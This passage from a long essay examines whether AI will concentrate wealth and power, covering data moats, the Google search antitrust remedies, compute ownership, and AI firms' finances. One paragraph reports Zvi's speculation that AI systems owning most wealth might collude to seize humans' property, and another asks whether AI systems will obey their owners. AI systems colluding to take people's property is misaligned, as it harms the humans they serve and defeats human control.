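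Slow change would give voters time to respond while employers and armies still depended on them. But people could still lose control, and Kulveit and colleagues describe how that could happen gradually. Change would also be faster in some places than in others. A new company can organize itself around AI from its first day, and a head of state can order an army to adopt it without waiting for hospitals and law firms to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor present their view as both a prediction and a prescription. They think many of the limits on AI's power lie in institutions rather than in the technology, and that people should keep those limits in place.

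### Would today's property rights survive?

The technology analyst Ben Thompson replied to Trammell and Patel in January 2026, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. He argues that if AI can do everything, everyone can have everything, so it may not matter who owns the robots. He also finds it odd that AI could become so capable and still remain under human control and subject to the property law of 2025, and he considers an AI that nobody controls more realistic. If abundance did arrive safely, he expects people's ideas about property would change a great deal.

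Trammell and Patel had already said that their conclusion depends on people using AI to lock in a more stable world, or at least to gain more control over what they leave to their descendants. Thompson reasonably doubts that this will happen, but he doesn't show that the conclusion would be wrong if it did. A change in property rights could also either spread wealth or concentrate it. Voters might take the robots from the rich, or whoever commands the robots might ignore everyone else's claims, which would produce a ruling class without any help from property law.

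Thompson also argues that people keep inventing new work. In 1810, 81% of American workers were in agriculture. Two centuries later only 1% were, but the rest had found better-paid jobs that nobody in 1810 could have imagined. He gives podcasting as an example. He expects people to keep wanting human company, human art and human lovers, and to spend a lot on impressing one another. Adam Ozimek, chief economist at the Economic Innovation Group, makes a similar case about the "human touch", according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 445*.

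Those jobs could well exist without keeping workers' share of income high. As Zvi reports, Patel replied that he didn't see why sports and restaurants would delay construction of a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure that collects a star's energy. If machines can expand without human help, human services have to compete for spending with everything the machines make. Trammell's ballet example is consistent with workers' share either staying high or falling. Thompson also hedges, encouraging his daughter to pursue art while working hard to build up capital for her.

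Thompson accuses Trammell and Patel of a double standard about human nature. They assume that people will resent those who own more, however comfortable everyone is, but dismiss the equally human wish to buy things from other people. This is a good criticism of anyone who objects to inequality only because of envy, but it has less force against the fear of a ruling class, which is about who makes decisions.

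Zvi thinks both sides are discussing a world that makes no sense. He asks why Trammell and Patel worry about charitable trusts accumulating wealth but not about AI systems doing so. He expects AIs to end up with nearly all property if the law lets them own it, and to have trouble doing business at all if it doesn't. He adds that once AIs held most of the wealth, they might agree to respect each other's property and seize what belonged to humans.

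He is just as critical of the economists who replied to them. He says they imagine the future as today's economy "in a trenchcoat" and keep assuming that people will still be useful for something. He also rejects the idea that free markets alone would provide for everyone. Even if prices fell a long way, people with no capital or wages would still starve. The economy would be so rich that a very small tax would prevent this, but the payments would amount to charity because the people receiving them would have no leverage.

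Inequality by itself doesn't bother Zvi. He would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and no ageing in a world where other people own galaxies, provided he could enjoy it in peace. One of his readers objected that such inequality could threaten that peace, because property rights have rarely lasted where many people felt they had no stake in them. The threat of revolt protects people only while they are still able to revolt.

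### Questions that divide the four views

- Can companies that control data keep competitors out for long?
- Will a few companies keep most of the profits from AI, or will competition pass the gains to users?
- Do people with the best AI pull further ahead, or do cheap versions catch up quickly enough?
- Could gene editing or embryo selection give rich families a large advantage that their children inherit?
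- Is income already moving from workers to owners, and will people pay enough for human work to stop it?
- Can voters, courts and laws still tax, restrain or remove the owners of AI once a state needs few workers and soldiers?
- Will AI systems obey their owners?

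## Does control of data bring lasting dominance?

Harari's comparison of data with land is weak, because any number of companies can use the same data at once. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call this property nonrivalry in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020). If ten carmakers each record a million hours of driving and pool the recordings, each can train its software on all ten million hours, whereas ten farmers who pool their fields still have only ten fields to share.

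A company can keep its data secret, though, and Jones and Tonetti expect companies to do so too often. A carmaker that sold its recordings would earn some money but might help a competitor drive it out of business. So data can work like land, as long as it stays secret and nobody else can collect equally useful records.

Competitors don't have to match the whole collection, because each extra piece of data usually adds less than the one before. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that doubling the training text cut a language model's prediction error by only about 6%. By the same formula, ten times as much text cuts it by about 20%. That can make a model noticeably better, but it is a small gain from so much more data.

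### When data keep competitors out

Data are a more serious barrier when nobody else can gather anything similar. A hospital group may have decades of scans and records of what later happened to the patients, which a competitor can't find on the internet. Search companies learn from what their users click, so the company with the most users keeps getting data that others can't buy. If the clicks improve the product and the better product attracts more users, the company's lead could keep growing.

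Even exclusive data doesn't guarantee success. The genetic testing company 23andMe collected DNA from about 15 million customers, and investors valued it at around $6 billion in 2021. It filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, and a nonprofit led by one of its founders bought the business, including its data, for $305 million. Customers needed only one test, and the company never found a profitable enough use for the results.

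### Google, Bing and the value of more searches

Web search is probably the best place to look for a lead that reinforces itself, since Google has about 90% of the global market. In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Judge Amit Mehta describes how Google's exclusive deals with companies such as phone and browser makers brought it far more searches than its competitors received. Those searches improved its results, and better results attracted more users and advertising money.

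Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, tried to separate the effects of data and habit. They recruited 2,354 desktop internet users and tracked their searches with a browser extension. When the researchers asked Google users to choose a search engine, only 1.2% switched to Microsoft's Bing. When they offered $10 for using Bing for two weeks, 58% switched, and a third of those kept using it after the payment ended.

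Another group got $10 to switch to Bing for two days, with no further instructions. Two months later, 46% of those who had switched were still using it. Some had come to prefer it, while others had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to.

To estimate the value of data, the team examined Bing's records for 43,991 search terms that it hadn't seen in the previous year. They measured how often people clicked on the top result as searches for the same term accumulated. After n searches, the click rate had risen by roughly

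0.0056 × (n^0.054 − 1) / 0.054

The first 100 searches add 2.9 percentage points, while the next 9,900 add only 3.8. Allcott and colleagues estimate that access to Google's click data would raise Bing's average click rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. Google's 89% share of the American desktop search market would hardly change.

One reason is that users don't seem to react much to the quality of search results. The team reversed the order of the results for some of the people it had paid to use Bing. These users noticed that the results were worse, but the team couldn't detect a significant drop in the share who stayed with Bing. The estimate is imprecise, though, and is also consistent with a drop of up to nine percentage points.

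This is fairly good evidence that more clicks would do little for Bing, which already has years of data. It is much weaker evidence about a newcomer, whose results would improve faster with more data. The researchers call this part of their work speculative because it covers only new search terms and relies on strong assumptions. They also disclose that three of the five used to work at Microsoft Research and that one has done litigation consulting for Google.

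Google's lead must then depend mostly on things other than data. In the team's model, Bing's share would rise from 11% to 24% if everyone paid attention, could switch without effort and knew how good Bing was. Google would still keep about three-quarters of the market, since most people do prefer it. Being the default protects Google mainly because most people never try anything else.

### A court orders Google to share

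In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. He decided on the remedies in September 2025 and issued the final judgment that December. Google must give qualified competitors information from its web index and some of its data on what users search for and click. It must also supply them with search results and ads while they improve their own. Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or stop paying to be the default search engine.

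AI companies can qualify too, because Mehta wanted to prevent Google from extending its dominance in search to AI. Recipients must meet security standards, show every year that they still plan to compete, and agree not to sell or share the data without permission. He had good reason to be strict, since the records probably contain very sensitive information about individuals. The original holder can still use data after it is copied, but the people it describes can lose a lot of privacy.

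Nobody knows yet how well this will work. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department and a group of states followed in February (Bloomberg Law, *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal*, 2026). In May, Mehta declined to suspend the data sharing, partly because it was still months away (MLex, *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit*, 2026). At the end of October the preparations were still unfinished, and the judge was growing impatient with the delays (Koenig, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*, 2026). The appeals court will hear arguments in January 2027 (Perlman, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*, 2026).

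Many economists doubt that shared data will be enough to end Google's dominance. The *Brief of Economists and Legal & Technology Scholars as Amici Curiae* (2026), which supports the government's appeal, points out that competitors also need to reach users, and that Google can always outbid them for the default position. If search earns $100 billion a year under a monopoly but $70 billion when two companies share it equally, letting a competitor in would cost Google $65 billion a year and earn the competitor only $35 billion. Google can therefore outbid the competitor for every default and still earn more than it would by sharing the market. The brief would let Google pay for default status on only a fraction of devices.

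Changing the defaults can also harm users. Allcott and colleagues estimate that making Bing the default on every browser would cut Google's share by 39 percentage points but leave users worse off by about $73 each per year, because many people who strongly prefer Google would never get round to switching back. They get a better result by making Bing the default for two weeks and then asking people to choose, which cuts Google's share by 15 points and does users no harm on average.

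Google has argued for years that extra data soon stops improving search results. But in its appeal, it warned that sharing its data would devastate its ability to compete in AI, according to the JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication. Both arguments serve Google's interests, but they don't quite contradict each other, because another billion clicks may help Google very little while greatly helping a competitor that has none.

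### What frontier models learn from

OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 without owning a search engine or a social network. It was not among the companies that Harari had named in 2018 as leaders in the race for data. The companies with the largest private stores of data had years to turn them into a lead in AI, but OpenAI, a much smaller company, took the lead before they did.

OpenAI could do this because early language models learned mostly from public text. About 60% of the training mix for GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT, came from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that anyone can download, according to OpenAI's 2020 paper on the model. When developers need private text, they can often buy it. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google would pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year for its posts, a fraction of the cost of developing a leading system.

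Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public text sometime between 2026 and 2032. A shortage could have made private archives much more valuable, but developers have partly got around the problem by producing their own data. They train models on synthetic data written by other models, and they use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts huge numbers of problems and software rewards the successful attempts. The Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train its R1 model in 2025, with mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. This method requires a lot of chips and people who know how to design the training, but no private archive. Compute and better algorithms have become scarcer inputs than data.

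Exclusive data still matter for work that a computer can't easily check, such as negotiating a contract or treating a patient with several illnesses. Developers train AI agents to do such work using input from experts and corrections from users. In 2025 Anthropic joined OpenAI and Google in training on consumers' conversations unless users opt out. A company with a billion users gets more corrections than a new competitor does. But the competitor can hire experts, or copy some of the leading model's abilities through distillation, which doesn't require access to the conversations.

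### Hayek's knowledge problem

Data might also bring power by letting whoever holds them run more of the economy from one place. In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could direct an economy efficiently. Friedrich Hayek replied in 1945 that no board could have that information. For example, a shopkeeper knows which customers will come back for a certain ice cream, and a haulier knows which truck is about to go home half empty. Much of this knowledge is hard to put into words, and some of it is useless by the next day. Hayek concluded that the people who have this knowledge should make the decisions.

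In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask what happens to this argument if AI can collect and use such knowledge. Their model has a headquarters and several local managers, as in a chain of cafés. A manager who owns her café has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because she could still profit from that knowledge if she fell out with headquarters. If nobody else can acquire the knowledge, the chain creates more value when she owns the café, which matches Hayek's conclusion.

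AI changes the result in two ways. It can extract local knowledge from sales records, transcripts and sensors, so that headquarters has it too, and it lets headquarters coordinate many more cafés at once. When the cafés are alike, central ownership is certain to be more efficient if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N+1)/(N−1))

Here N is the number of cafés and K is the number whose information headquarters can process. λ is how many times more valuable a manager's effort becomes when headquarters coordinates her café with others. α is the fraction of that effort's value, before any gain from coordination, that she could produce without headquarters.

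With ten cafés and an α of 0.3, coordination has to make a manager's effort more than 2.7 times as valuable if headquarters can handle only five of the cafés. If AI lets headquarters handle all ten, a factor of about 1.4 is enough.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They find early signs of all three in retail. In the 1980s a computer system at Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Firms that invest more in information technology have tended to grow larger.

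This evidence fits the theory but is a weak test of it. Almost all of it concerns ordinary computers, and retail chains had other reasons to grow, such as the lower prices suppliers give big buyers. Four retailers with 40% of sales are also much less centralized than a planning board. The model compares a headquarters with its own managers, so it doesn't show whether one headquarters would take over all the others, which may have equally good AI. Managers who expect to lose their independence also have a reason to hide what they know.

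The authors acknowledge that AI may handle rare situations badly, that some decisions have to be made faster than a signal can travel to the centre and back, and that laws may require a human judge or pilot. They expect these limits to weaken as AI improves. They also worry that large, centralized companies would have more money for lobbying and more control over what people read, and that people with fewer decisions to make would have less reason to get an education.

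A central database may also depend on people continuing to learn things for themselves. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a society in which people who work out their own problems also add a little to what everyone knows. If AI gives them good enough advice, they stop making the effort, and the shared knowledge can eventually disappear. Someone who controlled all the data would then control a shrinking source of knowledge. But this result is theoretical and assumes that shared knowledge comes from human effort. AI systems now make discoveries too, which could replace at least part of what people stop contributing.

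### Why AI might decentralize instead

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb says he thinks the same technology could move decisions away from headquarters. He points out that a café chain's headquarters also has knowledge that is hard to write down, especially about marketing and suppliers. Much of what the local manager does is already in the franchise manual. If AI makes headquarters' knowledge easy to copy, the manager can leave the chain and run an equally good café alone. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this could happen, but think central control still has the advantage when the cafés gain a lot from coordination.

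Goldfarb also cites an experiment in which individuals using AI did as well on an innovation task as teams without it. He expects AI to spread quickly, as personal computers and mobile phones did, and notes that 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024. But he warns that widely available AI could also help people carry out cyberattacks or build advanced weapons.

Some of his evidence is ambiguous about who holds power. Millions of small sellers run their own businesses through Amazon's marketplace and Shopify, so decisions about what to sell are spread among them. But the platforms set the fees and can remove a seller. Sam Altman's idea of a billion-dollar company with one employee, which both papers mention, is also hard to classify. An economy full of such companies would have many independent decision-makers, but most of the income could still go to very few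 people.

### Facial recognition in China

Harari's suggestion that AI could favour dictatorships is very broad. The best evidence on AI and autocracy concerns a narrower use, facial recognition in China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined records of local unrest with government contracts for facial recognition. Local authorities bought more of the technology after unrest. Once they had it, weather that normally encourages protest led to less protest there than elsewhere.

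The companies gained as well. In the two years after winning a government contract, they produced roughly 50% more software than before, including products for commercial customers. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman compared contracts that gave companies access to a lot of surveillance video with those that gave them little. The data-rich contracts led to significantly more commercial software, so the companies seem to have benefited from the data and not just the money. An algorithm that learns to recognize faces on police cameras can also work for a shop or a bank.

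This evidence comes closer than any other on data to showing a self-reinforcing hold on power. The state has data that nobody else can collect, the data improve the technology, and the technology helps the state suppress protest. But the Communist Party was already in power, and the companies depend on it rather than the other way round. We can also learn very little from facial recognition about whether a dictatorship could use AI to plan an economy, the part of the problem Hayek thought insoluble.

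### Who should own data?

In Jones and Tonetti's model, companies that own data give too little weight to privacy and share too little of the data with other companies. If consumers own the data, they can weigh their privacy against the money and sell the same records to many buyers, which comes close to the best possible outcome. Banning sales protects privacy but loses the benefit of many companies using the same data.

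But individual owners would have very little bargaining power. On the curve that Allcott and colleagues estimated, the ten-thousandth search for a term improves the click rate by less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. A company can easily do without any one person's records but not without everyone's, which is a good argument for bargaining collectively. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention, but don't endorse, proposals to create data trusts that would manage many people's data together and to treat supplying data as paid labour. Like wages, such payments could disappear, because developers that can make enough synthetic data will stop paying people for theirs.

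European law gives people rights over data without making them owners. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, people can see the personal data an organization holds about them, correct mistakes, and in many cases have the data deleted. They can also get a copy of the data they provided and take it to another service. Regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual revenue for serious violations. The EU Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, covers connected products such as cars and tractors. Users can get the data these products generate and share it with others, such as an independent repair shop. The largest digital platforms can't receive data this way, and recipients can't use the data to build a competing product.

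Privacy rules can also help the companies that already have the most data. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that in the week after the GDPR took effect, websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained relative to the rest. Most of this effect had faded by the end of 2018.

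Neither European law gives people a share of the profits from an AI model that learned from their data. Deleting someone's records from a company's database doesn't by itself remove what a model has already learned from them.

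## Are AI companies consolidating or competing?

A lasting lead in AI is more likely to come from chips, research staff and models than from data, since developers can usually buy or generate the data they lack. If a few firms kept those inputs to themselves, their owners could collect much of the income from automation. They would also have exclusive access to the best AI, and Forethought warns that such access could help someone stage a coup. In late 2026 the industry looks concentrated by some measures and fiercely competitive by others.

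### Why there may be room for only a few

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) starts from the fact that developing a frontier model is very expensive, but serving one more customer is cheap. The computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost about $130 million in 2023. A year later, OpenAI charged $1 for roughly 100,000 syllables of output from GPT-4o, which was probably close to the cost of producing it.

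The high cost of developing AI models favours big firms. Suppose two companies each spend $1 billion on a model and one cent on each answer. The company that sells 100 billion answers spends two cents per answer in total, while the one that sells 10 billion spends 11 cents. The larger company can make a good profit by charging three cents, but the smaller one would lose heavily at that price. The same model can also proofread a letter, plan a holiday and check computer code, so a firm can spread the cost of developing it over many industries.

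The number of firms that can survive depends on whether the market grows faster than the cost of competing in it. If customers pay $10 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and each firm must spend $1 billion a year to stay competitive, there is room for ten firms. If that spending then triples every year while the $10 billion surplus doubles, there is room for two firms after three years. If the surplus quadruples every year instead, there is room for 23.

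In 2024, Korinek and Vipra couldn't tell whether the AI market or the cost of staying in it would grow faster. As of 2026, the two seem to be growing at about the same rate. Total AI revenue was 4.2 times as high in October as a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI*. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

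Staff also tend to gather at the leading firms. Researchers want to work where there are plenty of chips and other good researchers, so a new firm has to pay them extra to leave.

Korinek and Vipra also describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which a company with better internal models uses them to develop the next model faster. This is a small-scale version of the intelligence explosion, and it could happen well before AI can do research on its own.

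They compare the industry to online platforms in the early 2000s. Many companies entered those markets and lost money for years, until most gave up and the survivors made monopoly profits. The comparison is imperfect because a social network is more useful when a person's friends are on it, whereas ChatGPT is about equally useful however many other people use it.

### Why leads have been hard to keep

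Korinek and Vipra revised their account of the market within about a year. Their September 2023 draft described a market in which OpenAI's GPT-4 was far ahead. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4. OpenAI's best model was still ahead of Google's best, but users comparing the two models' answers would be expected to prefer OpenAI's only about 55% of the time. Elon Musk's xAI had one of the top three models within 17 months of being founded.

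One reason is that staff can leave and compete with their old employer, as the former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic did. Competitors can also copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, and better algorithms make last year's achievements cheaper to repeat. Some companies also have good reasons to give their models away. Meta earned its money from advertising, so it lost little by releasing its Llama models for free, and anyone selling a similar model then had to compete with a free one.

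Staff moves can also help the largest companies. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a smaller developer, and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon and Google made similar deals that year. These deals remove a competitor much as a merger would, although legally nobody has bought the company.

### Revenue, valuation and commitments

Anthropic is the clearest example of rapid growth among the leading AI companies. Understanding AI reports that its annualized revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) rose from $9 billion at the start of 2026 to $81 billion in October. Investors valued the company at about $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market, according to the Associated Press's "Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever" (November 2026).

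That valuation reflects what investors expect Anthropic to earn. The company has also made spending commitments, which Fortune's "Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter..." (November 2026) puts at about $895 billion, or 11 years of revenue at October's rate. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts OpenAI's compute commitments at $750 billion. Very few newcomers could borrow enough for a contract of that size.

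The commitments also make Anthropic dependent on much larger companies. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that, before its stock market listing, the company disclosed promises to pay Google at least $114.5 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, whether or not it uses the computing capacity. Customers of the three firms' cloud services, which rent out computing over the internet, can buy Claude through their existing accounts. These sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. The three firms keep a fee, can see Anthropic's prices, and could promote their own models instead. Amazon has an economic stake of roughly 9% in Anthropic.

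Anthropic's growth has made its owners very rich without making the company independent. If the AI industry produces a ruling class, that class may well include people who were already powerful because they owned the cloud companies.

### Who holds the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its data don't cover every chip, but the increase is large enough to be good evidence that ownership is becoming more concentrated.

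OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the compute they use. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of how much compute each leading developer was using in December 2025, measured by the number of Nvidia H100 chips needed to provide it.

| Developer | Central estimate | 90% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
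| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

No developer in the table is far ahead. According to another estimate by Epoch AI, OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's AI compute, and all five developers together probably used less than half. But the leading developers have been adding compute faster than the rest of the world and may use a much larger share within a few years.

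Demand for compute is also growing faster than supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a rough calculation in which the amount of text the world's chips could generate grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. In a shortage, companies that signed long contracts early have chips, and latecomers may not get any at a reasonable price.

The cloud companies could therefore hurt a developer badly by refusing to renew its contract. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete for developers' business, and even SpaceX, which has its own frontier models, rents chips to Anthropic and Google. A developer that loses one supplier can probably find another, unless all the suppliers refuse it by agreement or on a government's orders.

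### Where AI staff go

The best data on staff come from Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*. They used about 535 million employment records to track people who left AI-related jobs for other firms in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. The tenth of firms that recruited the most of these people hired 56% of them in 2010 and 73% in 2022.

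Past hiring also helped firms to hire more AI workers. In the United States, a firm's expected new hires rose with its accumulated total raised to the power of 1.046. A firm that had already hired ten times as many AI workers as another could therefore expect about 11 times as many new ones. This is a small advantage over the ten times it could expect if new hires were proportional to past hires.

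The firms at the centre of this network changed often. Li and colleagues ranked firms by how well the moves of AI staff connected them to other well-connected firms, and defined the top tenth as the core. In the United States, an average of 27% of the core dropped out each year. When they repeated the analysis for workers in other jobs, the figure was less than 10%.

This suggests that AI talent was becoming more concentrated, but not always in the same firms. The data end in 2022, however, before the race that followed ChatGPT, and they cover AI jobs at companies as varied as Walmart and General Motors. So they can't show whether the few thousand people who know how to build a frontier model are now gathering at one or two companies.

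### Is AI research feeding on itself?

The strongest evidence for the intelligence feedback loop is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

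METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, and its rough guess, according to Bot Mutiny, is 80%.

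In informal polls and interviews, employees who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. That figure is hard to reconcile with research that is only twice as fast. Employees may be overestimating how much AI helps them, or they may be finishing their own tasks much faster and then waiting for experiments to run.

Faster research at Anthropic doesn't show that the company is pulling away, because its competitors may have sped up just as much. If Anthropic is moving at twice the old pace and a rival at 1.5 times, Anthropic gains half a year of progress at the old pace on that rival every year. Nobody has published a comparable assessment of Google or OpenAI, although OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher. When METR included models from all developers in its calculation, the estimated acceleration fell to 1.4. METR said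 this could be because earlier figures understated how good Anthropic's models were, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the benchmarks than others do.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Withholding the details is sensible if faster progress is dangerous, but it also means that Anthropic thinks its methods would help competitors catch up, and that it can slow them down by keeping those methods secret.

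### Falling prices

Falling prices are the best evidence that no company has been able to keep a particular capability to itself. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by an average of 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

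Benchmarks leave out some of what customers pay for, such as AI agents' failed attempts and people to check the results. Nils Lehr, a reader of the article, pointed out that AI companies have been losing money, so investors are subsidizing some of the low prices.

Falling prices don't prove that an industry is competitive, because even a monopolist would usually cut its prices to sell more if its costs collapsed. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) argues that open models threaten the leading companies less than people think, because the leaders' own models are also getting cheaper at every level of ability. He is right that the leaders can match many of the price cuts, but they still can't charge much for something a competitor gives away.

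### New leaders and open-weight models

The ranking of the best models changed during 2026. In April, Noahpinion thought Anthropic and OpenAI had pulled ahead, with Google among the followers. In October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis called Google's Gemini 4 Carbon "the new #1", and in November it put an OpenAI model in second place. OpenAI had long been the most popular supplier in a sample of 85,000 business customers of the payments company Ramp, but Anthropic caught up in the first half of 2026.

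First place is hard to hold, but the companies competing for it are a small group of very well-funded American firms. Four such firms may give customers plenty of competition, but for anyone worried about a ruling class, it matters more whether other firms, even dozens of them, can join the group.

Open-weight models are the main way for others to take part. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models that could run on a single consumer chip were at most a year behind the frontier on several tests. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models of any size are Chinese and are some months behind the strongest American releases.

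American businesses use the Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customize and good enough. The Record's "US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen" (November 2026) gives Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. It covers a report by two Republican committee chairs, who call the trend a security risk and want to ban the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also want the United States to build up its own open models. If Congress passed the ban without supporting American open models, it would protect the leading American companies from their cheapest competitors.

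Chinese developers may also find it easier to follow closely than to overtake. Morningstar's *Moats and Monetization in AI*, an analysis for investors, attributes their results to efficient algorithms and large-scale distillation from American models, and distillation alone can't put them ahead.

Comparisons of released models also understate the gap. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that it was using internally but had not released when METR published its assessment. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when these models are included. An open-weight model six months behind the best public model could be a year behind the leading companies' internal models.

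### How old AI can get cheap while a few firms keep the newest

The evidence for competition is mostly about the falling price of existing AI capabilities, while the evidence for consolidation is mostly about the advantage that revenue, chips and faster research give a few firms in developing new ones.

At the average rate Roodman and Bye found, a job that costs $1,000 when a model can first do it costs about $77 after one year and $6 after two years. By then, the leading companies are charging $1,000 for something harder. A developer can earn a lot this way without ever holding a monopoly for more than a few months, but it has to keep paying for the next model.

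The price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest when that level is new. Roodman and Bye found that it dropped 66% per quarter at first and 32% per quarter two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

Whether this cycle keeps power spread out depends on what people need AI for. Last year's model is good enough for most office work, but not for the contests that Noahpinion describes, such as cyberattacks and lawsuits. A group whose AI was always six months ahead of everyone else's could therefore become dangerous even if everyone had excellent AI for almost nothing, especially if research kept accelerating.

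### How a bust could leave fewer firms

If competition keeps profits as low as the low-margin argument implies, it could also bankrupt the weaker companies, leaving the survivors with more power.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Brookings Institution, 2026) that a bust like those in the railroad industry could allow the dominant firms to absorb their rivals, unless regulators act first. The AI and railroad booms are comparable in scale. Prospect's *AI's railroad to corruption* reports that the United States spent 2.24% of its GDP each year on the transcontinental railroad network between 1870 and 1890. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh expects spending on American data centres between 2025 and 2032 to equal 3.63%.

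AI developers are vulnerable because they have to pay for computing capacity even if customers don't want it. Not Boring's *Of Miracles and Moats* describes a scenario in which competition slows Anthropic's growth just enough that it has to sell itself to a company like Amazon or Apple because of these commitments. The buyer would get the models, staff and customers when few others could afford to bid.

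The likely buyers would be in trouble too. Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle were already spending more on equipment and buildings in 2026 than their operations brought in. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies, quoted in Business Today's *Who is really paying for the AI boom?*, estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic provided about 45% of the revenue of Google's cloud platform and 25% of Microsoft's in the second quarter. The two developers also account for 30–50% of the future revenue that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have under contract. Sharma (2026), in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, wants competition authorities to break up the cloud companies' stakes in AI developers beforehand, so that one company's failure doesn't spread to the others. Google would still have its search engine and Amazon its shops, but a company that sells only AI would have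 no other business to rely on.

A bust could also help smaller firms. Bankrupt companies would sell their chips cheaply, unemployed researchers would be easier to hire, and open-weight models would still be available to download. The industry might end up with many small suppliers of ordinary AI and even fewer developers at the frontier.

It isn't clear that a bust is coming, even though OpenAI raised only $11 billion of the $30 billion it had hoped for in its latest funding round, and Anthropic went from an operating profit in the second quarter to a loss in the third. By one estimate quoted in Understanding AI, Anthropic's revenue needs to grow only about 2% a month through 2030 to cover its costs, far slower than it has been growing. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, also thinks a shortage of money is unlikely to be the first thing that stops the leading developers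 from adding compute.

### What would show a lasting lead

Revenue and market value can rise for every company at once, so they are poor measures of whether one of them is escaping its competitors. Several other measurements would be more useful:

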